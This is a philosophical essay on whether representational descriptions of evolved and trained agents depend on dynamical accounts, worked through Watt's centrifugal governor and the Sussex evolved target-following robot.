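# Whether representational descriptions of evolved and trained agents depend on prior dynamical accounts

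## The claim that the dynamics must come first

Cognitive science offers two ways to explain how an agent (an animal, a robot, a simulated creature) behaves. A representational description says which of the agent's internal states stand for something, what they stand for (their content), and how the agent uses them. For example, a neuroscientist might report that certain cells in a rat's brain stand for places in a maze and that the rat uses them to plan its route. A dynamical account describes how the agent's state changes over time, using equations or an analysis of all the states it can be in, and need not mention that any state stands for anything. In *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance*, the philosopher Anthony Chemero (2000) argued that, for some agents, nobody can give the representational description without first having the dynamical account, and that the representational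 description then adds little.

The question arises most clearly for controllers that nobody designed. A controller is the part of an agent that turns what it senses into what it does. An engineer who programs a robot to record its distance from a wall knows which variable holds the distance because she named it, but an evolved controller has no variables named in this way. In artificial evolution, the experimenter starts with a population of controllers, usually small neural networks with random connection strengths, has each one control a body during a task, scores the result, and copies the higher scorers into the next generation with small random changes. After enough generations, some of the controllers may do the task well. Training uses a different procedure, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths of a single network to reduce its errors or increase its rewards.

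For both evolved and trained agents, the experimenter chooses the task and how to score performance, and the procedure sets the connection strengths. The result is a working system and a long list of numbers. The dispute is over what a researcher must know about the system before working out whether any of its internal states represent distances, walls or plans.

### States, attractors and coupling

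A playground swing is enough to introduce the vocabulary of dynamical systems. Two numbers fix the condition of an empty swing at any instant: its angle from the vertical, θ, and the rate at which that angle is changing, ω. On a plane with these two quantities as axes, every point is a condition that the swing could be in. The plane is the swing's state space, the set of all its possible states, with one dimension for each variable; a system with a hundred variables has a state space of a hundred dimensions. As the swing moves, its state traces a path through this space, and the equations of motion give the direction of the path at every point:

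dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − cω

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the swing, and c is a measure of friction. Anyone who has the equations and a starting point can work out the rest of the path.

Because of friction, the path of a gently moving swing spirals inwards to the point where θ and ω are both zero and the swing hangs still. That point is a fixed point, since a swing in that state stays there unless something disturbs it. It is also an attractor, since the swing moves towards it from nearby states. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A swing on rigid bars could in principle stay balanced upside down, but the lightest touch would bring it down.

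Now put a parent behind the swing, who pushes harder when it rises less than the child likes and eases off when it rises too far. The motion of the swing changes what the parent does, and the pushes change how the swing moves, so the two form a coupled system. If x is the state of the parent and y the state of the swing, the equations take the general form

dx/dt = F(x, y)

dy/dt = G(x, y)

with each state appearing in the equation for the other. The pair can have an attractor that the swing alone lacks: a closed loop in the joint state space, which is steady swinging at one height, and to which parent and swing return after a missed push. Nobody could find that loop by studying the parent alone.

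For an evolved robot, x would hold the activity of each unit in the controller, and y would hold variables such as the robot's position and heading. Many of these controllers are recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another so that the network's state carries over from one moment to the next. Researchers who favour dynamical accounts therefore analyse controller and surroundings together. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, observes that one can treat coupled systems as a single system. He counts this among the attractions of the approach because it overcomes the separation of mind and world that prevailed in experimental psychology and artificial intelligence. He thinks dynamical models complement rather than displace mechanistic accounts, which name a system's parts, what each does and how they are connected.

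### What counts as a representation

Small agents of this kind entered the philosophical argument in the early 1990s. Facchin recounts in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that opponents of representation could then cite Rodney Brooks's mobile robots and Randall Beer's dynamical analyses of simple agents, as well as arguments of principle. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that every such agent could steer by some signal in its environment. They called tasks representation-hungry when the target is absent or gives off only complex and unruly signals, and considered these tasks harder. Chemero complained instead that the arguments against representation "often suffer from a lack of attention to detail", and he set out to supply the detail, beginning with a definition.

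The definition is teleological, which means that it turns on what a state is for. A state R of a system is a representation if it meets three conditions:

1. R stands between a producer, a part of the system that brings R about, and a consumer, a part that uses R to guide what it does.
2. R has the function of adapting the consumer to some aspect of the environment, so that the system acts suitably towards that aspect, and it keeps this function even when the aspect is absent.
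3. R belongs to a system of such states, in which other states adapt the consumer to other, corresponding aspects of the environment.

Suppose a robot has a unit that becomes more active as the robot nears a wall, and that high activity turns the wheels away. The distance sensor is the producer and the motor circuit is the consumer. The unit's function is to adapt the motor circuit to the distance of the wall, and its graded levels of activity correspond to graded distances. If dirt on the sensor makes the unit highly active in an open room, the robot swerves from a wall that is not there. The unit still has its function, but it has misrepresented the room. The second condition has to allow for absence because a state that could never be wrong would hardly be a representation.

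Chemero's definition is lenient. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a stricter notion, the structural representation, which works as a map or a model does. They require that the representation correspond in structure to its target and that this correspondence guide action. The system must also be able to use the representation offline, away from its target, and to detect a mismatch between the two. The wall unit would probably fail the offline condition, since it works only while the sensor is driving it. Chemero does not require offline use, and his conditions admit even the governor of a steam engine, which other philosophers had put forward as a clear case of control without representation.

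Most of what follows depends on the word "function" in the second condition. The temperature of a wire in the robot might also vary with the distance to the walls, but it represents nothing unless its function is to guide the wheels, however strong the correlation.

### Two ways to do without representations

Chemero divides anti-representationalism into two theses. The ontological thesis is that cognitive systems contain no representations. The epistemological thesis is that the best explanations of cognitive systems need not mention representations, even if the systems contain them. Given the assumptions that define the debate, he finds reason to think that the ontological thesis is false, because states that meet the definition's three conditions appear even in the models that inspired the movement. He concludes that the epistemological thesis might turn out to be true.

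Later writers draw the same distinction under other names. Facchin, an anti-representationalist, separates eliminativism about entities from eliminativism about discourse, and reports that the movement generally holds both. (He lists Chemero's later work among its examples, although Chemero's 2000 position is eliminativist only about discourse.) Lee and Calder distinguish conceptual objections, that the supposed representations do not deserve the name, from empirical ones. The empirical ones include the "best theory" objection, that a theory without representations explains cognition better, and their case study of it is a version of Chemero's view. They point out that anyone who raises only this objection concedes that the notion of representation is coherent and potentially useful. An argument that representations are real therefore does not refute Chemero's main point. The Stanford psychologist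 Russell Poldrack concludes that the representations researchers identify in biological and artificial neural networks are legitimate in the philosophical sense. Chemero could agree and still ask what anyone gained by identifying them.

The "dynamical stance" in Chemero's title is the policy of predicting and explaining an agent from its dynamics, without looking for any further gain from asking what its states represent. The phrase echoes Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts what an agent will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires, without considering its internal workings. Chemero thinks the dynamical stance is worth adopting only if there is a large class of dynamical models that need no representational supplement and the best explanations of cognition fall within that class.

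He also identifies a serious difficulty for it, using an example from the history of physics. Ernst Mach held that physics should describe the relations between observable quantities and leave out unobservable atoms. His view lost, largely because physicists who believed in atoms could use that belief to devise new experiments. Psychologists have likewise used representational theories to decide what to look for next, whereas researchers often build a dynamical model after they have observed the behaviour it describes. A representational description could therefore be unnecessary in the finished explanation and still have been the only way to reach it.

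### Three claims and the argument for them

Chemero's case contains three claims that commentators tend to run together.

The weakest claim is the dependency thesis, which holds that a representational description of a system rests on a prior dynamical analysis of it. Chemero argues briefly that describing a system representationally requires some idea of what its states are for, and that this idea comes from the dynamics.

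The priority claim is stronger, because it makes the dynamical account a requirement rather than one support among several, and narrower, because it applies only to certain systems. It holds that nobody can have a representational description of those systems until the dynamical account is complete.

The redundancy claim is that once the dynamical account is complete, the representational description predicts nothing new. Chemero calls such a description a "gloss" added to an explanation that was already finished.

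A representational description may depend on a dynamical analysis and still be useful, just as a map depends on a survey but is more useful to a walker than the surveyor's notebooks. The priority claim implies the dependency thesis for the systems it covers, but neither implies that representational descriptions are redundant. Redundancy does not imply priority either, since investigators might decode a controller's representations first and find years later that a completed dynamical account made the decoding superfluous.

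One can set out the argument that joins them in steps:

1. A state is a representation only if it has the function of adapting a consumer to some aspect of the environment.
2. Nobody assigned functions to the internal states of an evolved or trained controller, so an investigator has to discover them.
3. To discover the function of a state, the investigator must know what that state contributes to the behaviour of the whole system.
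4. For the systems in question, this knowledge comes from the dynamical account of agent and environment.
5. A representational description of these systems therefore rests on a prior dynamical account (the dependency thesis).
6. Behaviour arises from agent and environment together, so nothing short of the complete dynamical account shows what a given state contributes.
7. Nobody, therefore, can have a representational description of these systems before that account is complete (the priority claim).
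8. The complete account already predicts what the system will do, including what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen.
9. The representational description therefore predicts nothing new (the redundancy claim).
10. If a description adds no predictions, the best explanation can leave it out, and so the best explanations of these systems need no representations.

The fourth step is open to challenge because investigators have other sources of information about function. An experimenter who evolves a robot writes the scoring rule and so knows exactly what selection favoured, whereas a biologist studying a frog does not. But the rule scores the robot as a whole, so the experimenter can learn from it that the robot is for avoiding walls, and not whether unit seven is for measuring distance or for keeping the wheels turning.

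In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin simulated the evolution of neural network controllers. They argued that evolved representations must carry information about the creature's environment, and can do so only if neural states are suitably isomorphic to environmental ones, meaning that the relations among the neural states mirror the relations among the things they stand for. An investigator could look for information and isomorphism in recordings of the two sets of states, without analyzing attractors. That may not be enough, because structural correspondences are easy to find, as Lee and Calder acknowledge. A pattern of activity that matches the layout of a maze also matches many other things, and something else must determine which of them the pattern represents.

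The sixth step moves from "some dynamics" to "all of the dynamics", and the coupling between agent and environment is not enough to justify it. A mechanic can learn what a car's thermostat is for without a complete theory of the engine. In some systems, every part may affect every other so strongly that no partial study is informative, but that has to be shown for each system. It does not follow from the fact that nobody labelled the parts.

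The tenth step moves the argument from prediction to explanation. A set of equations could relate every original placed in a digital copier to its copy, including the loss of resolution. The equations would predict each copy correctly, but someone who had only the equations would not know that the machine stores a coded image along the way, and in that sense would not understand the machine. Chemero's defender can reply that a complete dynamical account also covers internal states, so it already includes the stored image as a pattern of changing voltages. The critic will answer that this pattern explains the copy because it encodes the page, and that a description of the voltages alone does not make this clear. They disagree about whether one explanation can be better than another that predicts exactly as much.

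### What "first" can mean

The word "first" covers three different relations, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The claim that the dynamics must come first may be about the order of discovery, meaning which account the investigators had earlier. One can settle that by reading how the work went. But the order is weak evidence for any general thesis, since a laboratory of dynamicists will produce dynamical accounts first whatever the system is like.

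The claim may be about the order of justification, meaning which account supports the other. A researcher might guess correctly, before analysing the dynamics, that a unit stands for the distance to a wall. If she could defend the guess only by showing how the unit's activity changes the robot's path near walls, the dynamical account would come first in justification even though she produced it later. Chemero's argument needs at least this reading, because it concerns what an investigator is entitled to say about a state.

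Finally, "first" may mean that the dynamics make a state's content what it is. The order in which people discover facts can be the reverse of the order in which those facts depend on one another. Chemists recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew that having seventy-nine protons makes an atom gold. For controllers, the claim would be that a state stands for the distance of a wall because of its place in the dynamics. Chemero's own definition does not quite imply this, because it bases content on function, and on many accounts a state's function depends on what its predecessors did that led selection to keep them. Two controllers with identical equations but different histories could then differ in content, though rival theories of content disagree about whether this is possible.

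### How much dynamics counts as a dynamical account

There is a similar looseness in "dynamical account", and the strength of the dependency thesis varies enormously with it.

In its weakest sense, a dynamical account is a record of behaviour over time, such as when and how sharply a robot turns as it approaches walls. The dependency thesis is nearly trivial in this sense. An investigator must know something about how an agent acts near walls to report that a state leads it to act suitably towards them, and even someone firmly committed to representations has no reason to deny this.

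A more demanding account traces activity through the controller. The investigator records the units while the agent works, follows a disturbance from sensor to motor, and silences one unit at a time to see which behaviour fails. If this is the account that must come first, the thesis is substantive and plausible, since Chemero's definition mentions a producer and a consumer and one has to locate them somehow. It is less clear that such a trace is a dynamical account, because it describes parts and what they do, as a mechanistic account does. The distinction may not be sharp. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, disputes the received view that dynamical explanations work by subsuming behaviour under general laws, and argues that some of them are mechanistic explanations. Even so, a representationalist can agree that one must trace the mechanism first without conceding much,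 because Lee and Calder already define representations as components of mechanisms.

The most demanding dynamical account is a state-space analysis of the coupled system. The investigator writes down the equations for controller, body and environment together, finds the fixed points and other attractors, and works out how they move or vanish as conditions change. An experimenter who simulates an agent has every equation from the start, but she still has to analyse them to understand the agent's behaviour. If the dependency thesis requires this much, it is a strong claim. The priority claim is stronger still, because such an analysis is rarely complete for a network of more than a few units. Anyone who holds the priority claim at this level for trained networks in general must conclude that researchers who report representations in networks of thousands of units are not yet justified in doing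 so.

Chemero's redundancy claim requires something close to a state-space analysis, because neither a record of past behaviour nor a trace of activity predicts everything a system would do. But the evidence that makes the dependency thesis look obvious mostly concerns these simpler kinds of account. Evidence that representational descriptions depend on a record of behaviour does not show that they depend on a state-space analysis.

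### What would count against each claim

A representational description that investigators both reached and defended without a dynamical analysis of that system would be a counterexample to the dependency thesis. Whether there could be one depends on what counts as a dynamical analysis. If watching behaviour counts, there will be no counterexample. If the analysis must at least trace activity, one might come from a proof that any agent that succeeds at a certain task must carry certain information in its internal states, whatever its equations. If the thesis requires a state-space analysis, ordinary laboratory methods could supply one. Researchers often train a simple model, called a probe, to read a chosen variable from a network's internal activity, and then intervene by changing an internal state to see what the change causes. Suppose a probe reads "wall on the left" from a robot's controller,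 and the robot veers right when the experimenter writes the same pattern into the controller in an empty room. She would have good grounds for a representational description without having identified any attractors in the controller's state space.

To decide whether a representational description depends on a dynamical account, we have to ask what evidence would support the description without the dynamical results, not just which results came first. If the probe and the intervention still support it, the description did not rest on the dynamical results, even if those came earlier.

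A correct representational description of a system whose dynamical account was still incomplete would refute the priority claim for that class of systems. But the claim is made only "for certain systems", so a defender can exclude any counterexample from the class. The claim is testable only if its defender specifies beforehand which systems it covers, using a feature such as how tightly agent and environment are coupled rather than the failure of representational methods.

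The redundancy claim is harder to test on one system than on two, because a complete account of one system already yields every prediction about it. Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting points will have different equations. If a representational description of the first correctly predicts how the second will fail, before anyone has analysed the second, then the description provides a prediction that the complete dynamics of the first do not. A dynamicist could match this by finding attractors of the same shape in both networks. The question would then be which description applies to more systems, and how much analysis each requires.

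Experiments of this kind provide no evidence for or against the claim that dynamics determine content. Refuting that claim would require a convincing pair of cases with the same dynamics but states that represent different things. Whether such pairs exist depends on whether a system's history, or how someone uses it, can contribute to content, and Chemero's appeal to function allows for both.

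## The steam-engine governor

The best-known example in this dispute is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt built for the steam engine. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered it as a model of how a mind might work without representations. He argued that the governor controls an engine well although nothing in it stands for anything, and that it is therefore a better landmark for theories of cognition than the Turing machine, the abstract model of a digital computer. Bechtel and Chemero both replied that the governor does contain a representation, but they disagreed about whether that matters.

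### The device and its equation

A steam engine that drives a workshop of sewing machines speeds up when someone disconnects a machine and slows down when someone connects another. Watt designed a governor to keep the speed steady. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two arms hang from the spindle on hinges, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the valve that admits steam. When the arms rise, the linkage partly closes the valve and the engine slows. When they drop, it opens the valve and the engine speeds up.

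Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. That device would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure, calculate the valve adjustment that would produce it, make the adjustment and start again. To do this arithmetic, it would need an internal quantity that stood for the speed. Watt's governor does no arithmetic and does not work in separate steps.

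For the arms van Gelder used an equation that simplifies James Clerk Maxwell's analysis of governors:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of that angle. The symbol ω now means the speed of the engine, not (as it did for the playground swing) the rate at which the angle changes. The right-hand side has three terms:

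- (nω)² cos θ sin θ is the outward effect of the spinning. The constant n is the gearing, the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the engine, so nω is the speed of the spindle.
- (g/l) sin θ is the effect of gravity, which pulls the arms back down. The constant l is the length of the arms.
- r dθ/dt is friction at the hinges, which opposes any movement of the arms. Without it they would swing up and down for ever and never settle.

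The gravity and friction terms are the same as the swing's, with slightly different letters, so a governor's arm is in effect a swing that someone is also whirling round. A second equation has to describe how the engine's speed depends on the valve. Van Gelder gave only a schema for this equation, in which the change in speed is an unspecified function of the speed, the valve setting and other quantities.

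To find where the arms settle at a given speed, set their velocity and acceleration to zero. The outward term must then equal the gravity term, which gives

cos θ = g / (l n² ω²)

For a governor with gearing 1 and arms 0.3 metres long, g/l is 32.7, taking g as 9.81. At an engine speed of 7 radians per second (about 67 revolutions a minute), the cosine is 32.7/49, or 0.667, and the arms settle at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second, it is 32.7/64, or 0.511, and they settle at about 59 degrees. Below about 5.7 radians per second, the square root of 32.7, the cosine would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the arms hang straight down. At higher speeds, hanging straight down is still a fixed point, but like the swing balanced upside down it is not an attractor, and the slightest disturbance sends the arms outwards.

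### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder accepted an ordinary notion of representation, in which a state of a system stands in for something else and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it. He called it misleading to think that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, though he admitted the idea's appeal. He gave four reasons, which Bechtel takes up one at a time in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

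One of van Gelder's reasons for denying that the governor uses representations is that the usual explanations of it never mention them, and he concludes that the notion explains nothing. Bechtel replies that the absence of the word proves little. Van Gelder's own explanation is that the arms rise as the engine speeds up and close the valve as they rise. On Bechtel's view, this already describes the angle of the arms as a stand-in for speed that the valve uses. He thinks people leave this unstated because the device is simple enough for them to see it.

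Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for the angle to represent the speed. Bechtel agrees, and says that the user of the information supplies what is missing. The flywheel's speed cannot push a valve, so Watt inserted the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that a linkage could use. The three parts work on different principles (steam pressure turns the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and leverage moves the valve), and the arms connect the other two.

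The objection from lag is more troublesome. Except when everything is steady, the angle of the arms lags behind the engine's speed, and the arms keep moving the valve while they lag. Van Gelder therefore denied that the angle and the speed are even correlated. Bechtel answers with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a thing can represent something it rarely or never matches. If a radiation alarm is built to signal leaks and none ever occurs, every alarm it gives is false, but each one still represents a leak. On this view, a lagging arm represents the speed inaccurately.

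Van Gelder thought his remaining reason was the deepest. Arm angle and engine speed each determine the other at every moment, and he held that this relationship is too subtle and complex to be described as one standing for the other. Bechtel sees no incompatibility between this relationship and representation. When a driver watches the speedometer and eases off the pedal, she changes the reading, but the needle still shows her the car's speed.

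Chemero reaches the same verdict by applying his own definition. He treats the spindle as the producer and the valve as the consumer, and different angles correspond to different speeds. But he argues that to explain how the governor regulates an engine, one turns to the equations.

Bechtel and Chemero seem to me to have a stronger case than van Gelder on whether the arm's angle represents the engine's speed. But Bechtel's reply about lag assumes that we already know which speed each angle represents. If the engine is running at 8 radians per second, an arm at 48 degrees misrepresents its speed only if 48 degrees represents 7 radians per second. The dependency thesis is about how someone finds out that it does.

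### What a table of steady speeds can supply

Imagine an observer who has the governor in front of her and has never seen an equation for it. She disconnects the arms from the valve, drives the spindle at a known speed, waits for the arms to settle and measures the angle. After a few repetitions she has a table like this one (the figures come from the formula above, but a protractor would give her much the same):

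| Engine speed (radians per second) | Settled angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 25° |
| 6.5 | 39° |
| 7.0 | 48° |
| 7.5 | 54° |
| 8.0 | 59° |
| 9.0 | 66° |

Reading from right to left, she can say that 48 degrees stands for 7 radians per second. When she reconnects the linkage, she sees that rising arms close the valve, which identifies the valve as the consumer. She also knows the machine's purpose. By Chemero's standard, this is enough for a representational description, and she has reached it without writing down a differential equation.

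Her method is common. Bechtel observes that covariation is in practice a primary tool for discovering representations, and he cites the 1959 work of Jerome Lettvin and colleagues on the frog's eye. They found cells that fired more when small blob-like shapes moved across their part of the visual field. The recordings alone would have justified only the name "small-moving-blob detectors", but they called the cells bug detectors because a frog responds to the firing in a way suited to catching bugs. The governor's angle likewise varies with both the speed of the spindle and the speed of the engine, and the table doesn't show which of the two the angle stands for. It stands for the speed of the engine because the governor is there to keep the engine steady.

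The table does not cover the transition from one steady speed to another. Suppose the engine suddenly goes from 7 to 8 radians per second and some outside power holds it there. At that instant the arms are still at 48 degrees, for which the table gives 7. In the equation, the outward term has risen from 24.4 to 31.8 while the gravity term is still 24.4, so the arms begin to accelerate upwards at about 7.5 radians per second squared. A tenth of a second later they have risen only about two degrees, and someone reading the table would put the engine at roughly 7.15. If the hinges have almost no friction, the arms then swing past 59 degrees and reach about 69 before falling back. At the top of the swing the table would give 9.6, although the engine has been turning at 8 throughout. Friction reduces the overshoot and eventually brings the arms to rest at 59.

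A table that starts at 6 radians per second also doesn't show that below 5.7 the arms hang straight down, whether the engine is turning at 5, at 2 or not at all. In that range, their angle carries no information to the valve about the engine's speed.

The observer could discover both facts by experiment, by filming the arms after a jump in speed and by extending her table downwards until she found a row of zeros. But she would need a new film for every size of jump and a new table for every governor. The equation covers jumps of every size, and it gives the lower limit as √(g/l)/n, so doubling the length of the arms would lower the limit to about 4.

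So she can use the equation to work out when the representation is wrong, by how much, and over what range it carries any information. This adds substantially to the description she already had before using the equation.

### Nielsen's answer to Chemero

Nielsen replied to the redundancy claim in 2010. He reasoned that a representational account could add explanatory value only if it was as detailed as the dynamical one, and "the angle stands for the speed" is plainly not. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, sets out how Nielsen supplied the detail. He took van Gelder's equation for the arms and solved it for the speed of the engine:

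ω = (1/n) √[ (d²θ/dt² + (g/l) sin θ + r dθ/dt) / (cos θ sin θ) ]

Apart from constants, the right-hand side contains only the angle of the arms, its velocity and its acceleration. On this account, these three quantities together represent the speed exactly at any moment.

Just after the speed jumps from 7 to 8, the arms are still at 48 degrees, with no velocity and an acceleration of 7.5. The numerator is 7.5 + 24.4 + 0, which comes to 31.8 before rounding, and the denominator, cos θ sin θ, is 0.497. The ratio is 64, and its square root is 8, so including the motion of the arms gives the true speed immediately, whereas the angle alone gave 7.

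Bechtel now prefers this to his own earlier reply. The complaint that the arms misrepresent the speed, he says, comes from looking at the angle and ignoring how it is changing. He also reports Nielsen's point that the angle alone is ambiguous, since the arms pass through the same angle on the way up, when the valve is closing, and on the way down, when it is opening. Velocity tells the two cases apart. (It does less to recover the speed of the engine. In the formula velocity appears only in the friction term, so with good hinges nearly all the correction comes from the acceleration.)

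Nielsen's version still allows for error, as a representation must. If someone uses a stick to hold the arms at 59 degrees while the engine runs at 7 radians per second, the arms' velocity and acceleration are both zero, the formula gives a speed of 8, and the valve closes further than it should. Below 5.7 radians per second, the arms hang motionless and the fraction is zero over zero, so the richer description gives no more information about engine speed than the angle alone.

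Nielsen concluded that the two accounts are hard to regard as rivals, and that we should speak of a dynamical account of the governor's representational structure. Bechtel accepts this, with the reservation that the formula covers only a moment. Without the second equation, which describes the governor's effect on the engine, it leaves out how angle and speed influence each other over time.

An obvious objection is that Nielsen has only restated the dynamics, since his formula is van Gelder's equation rearranged and predicts nothing new. I think the objection is more damaging when put another way: the same algebra works for any quantity in the equation. Solving for g instead gives the strength of gravity from the motion of the arms at a known engine speed, but nobody would conclude that Watt's governor represents gravity to the valve. The rearrangement shows that the information is there.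 To conclude that the arms represent speed and not gravity, we also need to know what the linkage does and what Watt wanted, and the observer with her protractor already knew both.

The valve probably does not use the extra detail either. In van Gelder's model the linkage is rigid, so the valve's opening at any moment depends only on the arm angle at that moment. When the engine jumps to 8, the arms' acceleration reflects the correct speed, but the valve stays where it would be at 7. Chemero's definition ties a representation to what its consumer does with it, and by that standard the lagging angle seems a better candidate than Nielsen's exact combination. A defender of that combination could reply that over the next second the valve follows the arms' whole movement, including their velocity and acceleration, and that the steam it admits reflects all of it. This is true, but the consumer's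 response is then a process spread over time, while Nielsen's formula gives the speed at an instant.

Pim Haselager and colleagues raised a related worry in 2003, that calling the arms a representation may help someone understand the governor even if the governor itself contains no representation. They argued that matching one thing's structure to another's is too unconstrained a test to settle the question. Bechtel answers that a governor is a controller, that a controller can regulate something only if it is connected to it and carries information about it, and that these two relations make something a representation. He thinks this holds however the controller originated, even by chance. If he is right, an investigator can look for representations mechanistically, by tracing connections, without knowing the controller's history or doing a state-space analysis.

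### Engine speed as a constant and as a variable

Van Gelder's deepest reason is that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other. This relies on the coupled equations, and the philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen examined how those equations work in 2022. Engine speed is a constant in the equation for the arms, which van Gelder derives by imagining the governor disconnected from the valve, so that the arms respond to the engine but don't affect it. Engine speed varies over time only in the schematic second equation.

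Treating the speed first as fixed and then as variable is useful. Holding it fixed shows where the arms would settle and how far they are from settling. The modeller can then let the speed vary and work out how the system changes over time. Randall Beer and Paul Williams use the same method, which they call a quasistatic approximation, to analyse a simulated agent with an evolved controller.

The mathematics of coupled systems captures the governor, and van Gelder inferred from this that the relation of representing must be "too simple to capture the actual interaction". Weinberger and Allen reply that his equations are also a way of representing the governor, with simplifications of their own. The fact that these equations can describe the governor does not show that they are necessary, or that they set the minimum standard for an adequate description. The smoothness of the mathematics also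 does not show whether a system divides into parts with separate jobs. Van Gelder makes such a division in his own model when he considers what the arms do at a given speed separately from what the speed does at a given valve setting.

None of this proves that the angle represents the speed. It removes a reason for thinking that it could not. (Van Gelder's observation that the governor does not work in discrete steps is untouched, but that counts against describing it as a computer, and a representation need not take part in a computation.)

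To find that an arm angle of 48 degrees stands for 7 radians per second in her table, the observer held the speed constant and let the arms settle. This is the experimental equivalent of fixing ω in van Gelder's first equation. She did not need to know how the engine responds to the valve, and neither did Nielsen, whose formula comes from the first equation alone.

### Which dependency thesis the governor supports

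The dependency thesis might demand any of three strengths of dynamical account, and the governor supports the two weaker demands. Saying what the angle stands for requires some record of how the arms behave at different speeds, and saying that the valve uses the angle requires tracing the linkage. An investigator with both can state and defend the description, as the observer did. The state-space analysis is necessary for the harder task of saying how accurate the representation is while the speed is changing and where it fails. Someone who wants "the angle stands for the speed" to include those details does depend on the equation for the arms.

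The priority claim, that no representational description is possible until the dynamical account is complete, fails for the governor. Van Gelder never completed his account, since his second equation is only a schema, but philosophers still argued over what the arms represent. The history also contradicts the claim. Watt, who adapted the device from windmills, knew what the arms were for, and Maxwell didn't analyze its dynamics until the following century.

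The redundancy claim is easier to defend. The two full equations are enough to predict everything the governor will do, and Nielsen's rearrangement adds no predictions. Describing the governor in terms of representation also leaves some of its behavior unexplained. On the engines Watt worked with, the governor's oscillations died away quickly, but as Bechtel notes, on later and more powerful engines it could oscillate around its target speed indefinitely. The angle represented the speed and the valve used it on both kinds of engine. The difference in behavior depended on friction, delay and the strength of the coupling, and can be explained only by the dynamics of the governor and engine together.

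The governor is an easy case in one respect, because everyone in the debate knows what Watt wanted it to do, so nobody had to discover what its arms were for.

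## The Sussex target-following robot

Chemero chose evolved robots at the University of Sussex as examples of machines whose parts nobody understood in advance. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) used artificial evolution to wire a controller that steered a robot towards a white paper target. The same controller also followed a moving target, and the team had to analyse it to find out how. Chemero accepts that such a robot has both a dynamical and a representational description, but he ranks the representational one second because he thinks it depends on the dynamical one and adds nothing to it.

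### What evolved, and how the team scored it

The robot is a cylinder about 15 centimetres across that hangs from an overhead frame, or gantry. Motors on the frame move it as though it had a left and a right wheel, and a camera views the room through a mirror that turns to face the way the robot is heading. The network runs on a computer beside the gantry. The team used a real room because the computation needed to simulate vision rises steeply as the scene becomes more complicated.

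The controller received three numbers rather than the camera's picture. Each number was the average brightness of a small circular patch of the picture, on a scale from 0 to 15. Evolution set only the position and size of the three patches, the number of internal units in the network, and which units excited or inhibited which others. All connections had the same strength and delay.

In the first task, white paper covered 150 centimetres of one long wall. At 20 moments during a trial of about 25 seconds, a program noted the robot's distance Y from the opposite wall, and it added up the results:

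E₁ = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₂₀

A robot that reached the white wall early and stayed there scored highest. The team then replaced the paper with a target only 22 centimetres wide and scored the robot by its distance d from the target's centre:

E₂ = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀)

Each controller had four trials from the same far corner, facing a different way in each, and its fitness was its worst score. This meant that a controller that simply drove forwards could not get a high fitness by happening to face the target in some of its trials. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution*, had used the worst of eight trials for an earlier, simulated robot. They considered this a much more reliable way to get robust controllers than using the average or best score.

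Two runs from random populations of 30 made little progress in 15 generations, so the team watched a random population and picked a controller that moved forwards and changed its movement when the white target came into view. They filled a new population with copies of it, and very fit controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. They then started evolving controllers for the small target from the twelfth generation of one such run, and within six more generations they had the controller discussed here.

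The robot coped with new starting positions, new target positions, and smaller and differently shaped targets. When the team pushed a white cylinder around the arena, the robot followed it, although selection had never rewarded following anything.

### How the target follower works

The evolved controller uses only two of its three patches. The active part of the network has a dozen units, and three of them drive the motors: one turns the left wheel forwards, one turns it backwards, and one turns the right wheel forwards. Harvey and colleagues worked out what the robot does for each combination of inputs:

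| Brightness of patch 1 | Brightness of patch 2 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | turns on the spot, noisily |
| low | medium high | moves in a circle of medium radius |
| low | very high | turns on the spot |
| high | any | moves straight ahead |

When both patches are dark, the robot turns until something white enters patch 1. It then drives straight, and inhibition between the motor signals keeps it straight for as long as patch 1 stays bright. If a moving target slips out of the patch, the robot turns until it finds the target again. It follows targets surprisingly smoothly, without the jerkiness that stopping to spin at every correction would cause. The team attributed this largely to the way the robot circles when patch 2 is fairly bright and patch 1 is dark.

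The robot's turning relies on a software error. The team had intended unit 5 to respond to touch, but the error had switched off the touch sensors, and the unit produced random activity between 0 and 0.25 instead. In the evolved network, this noise feeds two coupled feedback loops, which keep the robot turning when it sees nothing.

Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, had already shown how feedback loops can drive a robot without any input from its sensors. A unit in these networks adds up its inputs, adds a little noise and halves the total, and its output cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If a unit feeds back on itself, its output follows the rule

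output now = k × (output one cycle ago + noise)

where k is half the number of loops. With one loop, k is 0.5 and any chance fluctuation dies away. With three loops, k is 1.5, so a fluctuation grows by about half on every cycle until the output reaches its maximum. The team calculated that this was almost certain to happen within 40 cycles, the least that the network went through for each step of the simulated robot. The output then stays at the maximum. The noise can subtract at most 0.1, and 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, which is still above the limit. A loop that passes through several units has the same properties.

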